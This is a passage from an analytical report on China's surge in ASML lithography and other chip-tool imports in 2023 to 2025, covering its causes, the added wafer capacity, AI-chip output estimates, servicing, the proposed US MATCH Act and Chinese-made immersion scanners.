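Other toolmakers also sold more to China, as would be expected if new fabs were behind the surge, since a new fab needs machines for etching, deposition, cleaning and inspection as well as lithography. The five companies' combined revenue from China grew by 66% between 2022 and 2024, to $38 billion, and rose from about 25% to 39% of their total revenue. Some of them gave the committee the same explanation as ASML, that customers elsewhere had cut spending in 2023, which let them ship orders that Chinese customers had placed in 2021 and 2022. *DRAM Leads the Memory Pricing Rebound* (Vaux, 2023) likewise attributes a higher sales forecast at Tokyo Electron to Chinese investment in mature chips, which was making up for weak leading-edge demand.

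Lithography, however, grew much faster than the rest in 2023. Hsiao's customs tables have a category made up mainly of lithography machines, and imports in that category rose by 179%, from $2.5 billion to $7.1 billion. Imports of all the other chipmaking equipment in the tables rose by about 26%:

| Equipment imported by China | 2022 ($bn) | 2023 ($bn) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly lithography | 2.55 | 7.10 | +179% |
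| Chemical vapour deposition | 3.72 | 4.88 | +31% |
| Physical vapour deposition | 1.10 | 1.41 | +28% |
| Dry etching | 3.75 | 4.40 | +17% |

Chinese companies make some etching and deposition tools themselves, which holds down those imports, but this could hardly account for such a large gap. Fab construction alone would have raised lithography imports roughly in line with imports of other equipment, so the extra growth must have had a cause specific to lithography. One possible cause is ASML's undelivered orders, particularly as Dutch deliveries had fallen in 2022. Another is that buyers worried more about losing access to scanners than to other tools, since no Chinese company could supply a commercially viable DUV machine. The customs figures do not show how much each contributed.

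Wennink argued that the demand was real because China needed far more mature and mid-critical chips than it made. He said the country accounted for more than half of the world's investment in renewable energy and was expanding its power grid, telecom networks and electric car production, all of which mostly use these chips. He and Dassen also said that Chinese customers had responded to the American controls of 2022 by shifting their plans from advanced chips back to older ones.

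If so, the controls also led to purchases that were not pre-buying. A chipmaker that gives up on 7 nm and builds a 28 nm fab still needs many DUV scanners, and it can use them immediately. China's wish for self-sufficiency is also partly a response to the controls. State-owned companies provided 69% of the five toolmakers' Chinese revenue in 2024, and they can keep building fabs for policy reasons when the market is weak.

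### Dassen's argument against stockpiling

When ASML forecast in October 2025 that Chinese demand would fall in 2026, reporters asked Dassen whether earlier stockpiling was the reason. He ruled it out because the systems ASML ships "are actually in a chips factory" (Sterling and Vifflin, 2025, *ASML plays down Chinese tool stockpiling, impact of rare earth restrictions*). A group of US lawmakers had argued that same month that Chinese firms were trying to get ahead of further controls by buying more tools than the country needed.

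Dassen's argument is good evidence that buyers were not storing large numbers of scanners uninstalled. ASML's staff install and service the machines, so he was in a position to know where they were. But a chipmaker can install a scanner a year or two early and run it at part capacity, as SMIC's spending and utilisation in 2023 suggest. In that case, Dassen's statement and the lawmakers' complaint could both be true.

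On that day's results call, ASML (2025) described its recent Chinese business as "in no way normal". Pre-buying would lead to the kind of fall ASML forecast, because a fab that has taken its machines early needs fewer later. heise online's *Lithography systems* reports the company's alternative explanation, that it had "underserved" China before 2022 and had since been working through a large backlog. The backlog fits 2023 well. But at the rate China was buying, the €7 billion of Chinese orders outstanding in September 2023 would have been filled by the third quarter of 2024, and purchases stayed high until the end of 2025.

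### The weight of each explanation

The main reason for the 2023 rise was the late delivery of old orders, which delays elsewhere made possible. The undelivered orders were large enough to cover the year's shipments, and purchases of dry machines rose almost as much as those of immersion machines. Buying machines ahead of the expected ban explains at most about €1.0 billion of the €6.4 billion, and probably part of the rush in December. It may also have inflated orders in 2021 and 2022, by an amount nobody outside the companies can measure. New mature-node fabs account for much of the underlying demand, but they do not explain why deliveries jumped suddenly in the middle of the year.

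In 2024 old orders could cover only about half of the €9.0 billion. Delays elsewhere still mattered, since sales outside China fell by almost exactly as much as sales to China rose. The new orders came from both fab construction and fear of further controls, but the evidence does not show precisely how much each contributed. Fear of controls probably mattered more than it had in 2023, given the large increase in 1980i orders and SMIC's decision to take equipment early. Construction was probably still the larger factor, because China's share of dry machines kept rising and other toolmakers' sales to China also grew strongly.

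## What the machines add to China's chip capacity

China received about 146 immersion scanners and 298 dry ones from ASML in 2023 and 2024. ASML does not publish these numbers. They are its worldwide unit sales multiplied by China's share of each type, which the House Select Committee on the CCP worked out from company data. The average prices in the table are calculated from the breakdown of machine revenue in ASML's results.

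| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion scanners sold worldwide | 125 | 129 |
| Average price | €72m | €74m |
| Immersion scanners sold to China | about 56 | about 90 |
| Dry scanners sold worldwide | 271 | 245 |
| Average price | €12m | €13m |
| Dry scanners sold to China | about 141 | about 157 |

These counts fit China's spending reasonably well. At average prices, the machines would have cost €8.8 billion in 2024, when China's actual purchases were €9.0 billion, including some inspection equipment. The 2023 machines would have cost €5.7 billion, about 10% less than actual purchases, perhaps because China bought more of the expensive models before the Dutch export controls took effect.

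AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* counts about 180 DUV machines imported by China between 2021 and 2024. This figure must cover only immersion machines, because the total including dry machines is over 440 for 2023 and 2024 alone. Subtracting the 146 immersion machines imported in 2023 and 2024 leaves about 34 for 2021 and 2022, so China received roughly four times as many during the surge as in the two years before it.

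Deliveries stayed high in 2025. ASML sold 131 immersion scanners worldwide that year, according to Tom's Hardware, at an average of about €78 million. If immersion scanners made up three quarters of China's €8.1 billion in purchases, as they did in 2024, China received roughly 80 more. The number could be somewhat higher, because worldwide sales of dry machines fell sharply. ASML's *Financial performance*, from its 2025 annual report, gives total DUV sales of 279 machines, down from 374.

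### From scanners to wafers

A scanner's contribution to a fab depends on how many times each wafer has to pass through it:

wafers per month = scanners × wafers per hour × hours × utilisation ÷ immersion exposures per wafer

An immersion scanner that exposes 250 wafers an hour and runs for 70% of the 730 hours in a month would make about 128,000 exposures. That would support about 12,800 finished wafers a month if each needs ten immersion exposures, as wafers of 28 nm chips might, or about 3,650 if each needs 35, as wafers of 7 nm chips made without EUV might. These inputs are illustrative, and real values vary with the scanner model and the chip design.

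Multi-patterning uses the same lens and light, so an NXT:1980i delivered to a 28 nm fab could also print 7 nm chips, though it would produce less than a third as many wafers, with more defects on each. The House Select Committee on the CCP says the newer NXT:2000i, 2050i and 2100i can work at 5 nm and in some cases 3 nm, but ASML told the committee that this would also require advanced deposition and etching equipment.

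For all 146 scanners, the formula gives about 1.9 million wafers a month if each wafer needs ten exposures, or 530,000 if it needs 35. Both are upper limits that China will not have reached, because a new fab takes time to install and tune its equipment, needs many other tools, and rarely keeps every scanner equally busy. Some of the machines also went to memory makers, whose chips need a different number of exposures, and some probably went to fabs that Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC run in China.

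The dry machines, two thirds of the scanners China received, add capacity on their own only for mature chips.

Market shares suggest most of the new capacity was for mature chips. The committee found that China's capacity for advanced logic, at 16/14 nm and below, had grown only modestly since 2020 and remained a small part of the world total, while its share of mature production kept rising. Chinese companies had a low single-digit percentage of the advanced logic market and a mid-to-high single-digit percentage of the memory market. The committee wanted tighter controls, so it had no obvious reason to understate China's advanced output.

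### Advanced chips and AI processors

SMIC was already making 7 nm chips for Huawei in 2023, so it had developed that process before most of the surge's machines arrived. It is now expanding plants in Beijing for 7 nm and 14 nm chips, according to Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?*. *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026), by the analysis firm TechInsights, describes a teardown of a Huawei phone processor, the Kirin 9030, which showed that SMIC had made it with DUV on N+3, a newer process that goes beyond 7 nm. TechInsights considers the phone chip production quality but does not expect the process to work for data-centre AI chips, because yields on such large chips would be too low.

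Size matters because a larger chip is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random and 60% of small chips work, a chip with six times the area works only when six such areas in a row are clean:

0.6⁶ ≈ 5%

Designers can make some faulty large chips usable by switching off the defective parts, so actual yields are higher than this, but the losses are still severe.

Estimates of China's AI-chip output differ widely. The House Select Committee on the CCP cites a US government assessment that Huawei would make at most 200,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025, and press reports of output equivalent to 250,000 of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's most powerful model at the time. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated 800,000 for 2025, which the committee attributes to a stockpile that Huawei may have acquired through a foundry's breach of export controls. The firm expected output to fall to about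 300,000 in 2026 if there was still a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked DRAM chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly.

Not all of Huawei's processors came from Chinese fabs. SemiAnalysis reports that Huawei obtained thousands of leading-edge wafers from TSMC by ordering through other companies. Any Ascend chips cut from those wafers were made without scanners in China.

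A rough calculation suggests that the number of scanners did not limit AI-chip production. If a wafer holds 80 large processor dies, 20% of them work, and each finished chip combines two, as the 910C does, then one wafer yields eight chips. Making 300,000 chips a year would take about 3,100 wafers a month, which by the formula above is less than the output of one immersion scanner at 35 exposures. Even if only 5% of the dies worked, four scanners would be enough. A real production line needs more, because it also makes phone chips and cannot share one machine perfectly among all its layers, but the total would still be small compared with the 146 that China received.

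Scanners would matter much more if China tried to match American output. The committee cites an estimate that US companies would produce and deploy over 14 million AI chips in the United States in 2025, many of them with two to four times the performance of a 910C. On the same assumptions, if the average American chip equalled two or three 910Cs, China would need about 80 to 120 scanners working on nothing else to match the combined performance of those chips. The scanners it bought in 2023 and 2024 could in principle be enough, but China would first need far more high-bandwidth memory, better yields, and enough etching, deposition and inspection tools.

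The surge may have helped China produce memory chips. CXMT, a Chinese DRAM maker that plans to produce high-bandwidth memory in volume, belongs to a group that bought from ASML, and DRAM production uses immersion scanners. But high-bandwidth memory also requires stacking the chips and wiring them together, which takes other equipment, so more scanners would remove only part of the bottleneck in producing it.

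Machines bought for mature fabs could also end up on advanced lines. The committee suspects this may be happening with the NXT:1980i. Diverting even a few would matter, because ten could support about 36,500 wafers a month at 35 exposures per wafer. Scanners are harder to move secretly than most equipment because they are very large and ASML's own engineers usually maintain them.

### Service and spare parts

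Scanners need constant attention, so ASML keeps staff at its customers' fabs to calibrate the machines, do preventive maintenance and replace worn parts, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. The newsletter reports that American toolmakers are barred from servicing equipment in China's advanced fabs, while ASML and Tokyo Electron still can. Washington has objected to this for years. Fortune (2024) reported in April that the Biden administration was pressing the Netherlands to stop companies from servicing sensitive machines they had sold before the Dutch controls.

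Some experts told ChinaTalk that China's most advanced equipment would stop working within a year without foreign support, but ChinaTalk's own assessment is less severe. Most of ASML's field engineers in China are Chinese, hired locally or through subcontractors, and would still be there if the company left. Getting parts would be harder. A DUV scanner's laser wears out, and replacements usually come from Cymer, which ASML owns, or Gigaphoton of Japan. A Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, might be able to supply a substitute, and unauthorised vendors already sell copies of many parts.

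Chinese fabs have begun to work around the limits on support. Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times, reports that SMIC and other state-backed chipmakers have been improving the alignment of older immersion scanners using reverse engineering and grey-market parts. This is evidence that they can do some of ASML's work themselves, though upgrading one subsystem on a working machine is easier than keeping hundreds running for years without the manufacturer.

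A service ban would probably reduce output gradually, as parts ran out and alignment drifted. Advanced lines would be affected first, because multi-patterning leaves little room for error. The ban would also affect machines that China bought long before the surge, so it would be much broader than a ban on new sales.

### The House proposals and the MATCH Act

In October 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP concluded that controls on individual companies had slowed China's advanced production but left large gaps. Chinese firms could set up new entities that were not on any list, or buy machines for a mature fab and use them elsewhere. Even companies on a list could often still buy machines. Between 2021 and 2024, one toolmaker applied for 196 US licences to supply SMIC or its affiliates. The Commerce Department approved 110 and refused 22, though the approved exports were probably for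 making mature chips.

The committee therefore recommended country-wide controls on all equipment that can process 300 mm wafers, the standard size in modern fabs, and on older immersion scanners such as the 1980i. It also wanted allies to restrict servicing at advanced fabs and limit sales of components to Chinese toolmakers. If the allies refused, it said, Washington should apply its own rules to their machines, because these contain chips made with American technology. The committee argued that without foreign equipment, China's production of advanced chips "would grind to a halt".

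The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, would write parts of this programme into law. Members of both houses of Congress introduced versions in April 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee has approved it, but it had not become law by late November. Tom's Hardware reports that it would ban selling immersion DUV tools to SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT and YMTC, and servicing the scanners they already have. The Netherlands and Japan would have 150 days to adopt matching rules, after which the United States could impose its own on ASML and Tokyo Electron. According to ChinaTalk, the bill would also stop a future president from loosening the existing controls and would cover any Chinese fab that makes advanced chips.

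The bill's supporters say that years of negotiation have failed to close the servicing gap, and that American companies have given up business that their foreign rivals kept. ChinaTalk considers the bill worthwhile for anyone who highly values keeping the largest possible lead over China, but doubts that it would halt production at Chinese fabs.

ASML has called American restrictions on its DUV sales to China counterproductive. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion, most of what ASML expects from China in 2026. The company was less gloomy in 2022. The House report quotes Wennink saying that year that if China were shut out of growth, customers would build the fabs elsewhere and ASML's outlook for 2030 would not change much.

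The Dutch government formally rejected the US MATCH Act in November 2026, citing sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). The government told Politico that the bill's reach over ASML's Chinese sales was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). The Netherlands already licenses every immersion scanner bound for China, so the dispute is as much about who controls these sales as about what China may buy. ChinaTalk compares it to 1982, when the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from working on a Soviet gas pipeline and gave up within months after European governments ordered the companies to continue. It thinks the MATCH Act would cause less anger, because the allies have had years of warning and the bill threatens particular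 companies rather than their energy supply.

### Chinese-made immersion scanners

China has started making its own immersion scanners. The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported in July 2026 that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun production, and Tom's Hardware names the company as Shanghai Aishengna. Raaijmakers (2026), in *Precision makes headlines, productivity wins markets*, gives the reported plan as five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, and writes that the news unsettled investors but caused little alarm in the industry.

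Five machines are less than 4% of ASML's annual output of immersion scanners. Twenty would be about a quarter of what China probably bought from ASML in 2025, which would be a more significant addition if the machines worked as well as ASML's. Tom's Hardware reports that they still trail ASML's in performance and build quality, and that fabs may need many months to qualify them for production. Each machine also needs a suitable laser, a light-sensitive coating, and a machine to apply the coating.

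The AI Futures Project forecast in June that Chinese scanners capable of 7 nm would enter large-scale commercial use between 2032 and 2038, based on how long the same progress took elsewhere. The global industry needed 30 years to get from its first experimental DUV tool in 1988 to commercial 7 nm production in 2018. Adding 30 years to 2002, when China's older scanner maker, SMEE, was founded, gives 2032. Commercial 7 nm production came 27 years after ASML's first commercial DUV tool, and adding 27 years to 2011, the year of SMEE's equivalent tool, gives 2038.

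A second method starts from a machine made by Yuliangsheng, a company linked to Huawei, that SMIC was reportedly testing in 2025. The group judged it similar to ASML's machines of 2007. ASML produced a scanner capable of 7 nm eight years after that, and TSMC was using such scanners in commercial production after 11 years. Counting the same intervals from 2025 gives a range of 2033 to 2036 for China.

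All these dates are based largely on ASML's history, and Chinese engineers have advantages that ASML lacked. They know which designs worked, can take apart imported machines, and have hired former ASML staff. AI could also speed up their software and research. But China's suppliers of optics and other parts have less experience than ASML's. The forecast is for reliable 7 nm production in large volumes, so the start of production in 2026 does not contradict it. However, 20 scanners in regular use at Chinese fabs next year would be a reason to expect reliable, large-volume production sooner.

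Imports from ASML have probably slowed China's effort to build its own lithography machines. A scanner maker improves its machines by watching them run on real wafers, and Chinese fabs have had little reason to risk their output on a worse machine while they could buy a better one. A ban would give domestic makers more willing customers. The House committee expects a broad ban to slow them instead, because China would have to replace every kind of foreign tool at once and would have fewer working fabs in which to test the replacements. In lithography, the immediate loss would almost certainly exceed the gain, since five or 20 inferior machines a year cannot replace about 80 from ASML. That could change in the 2030s if the Chinese machines improve.
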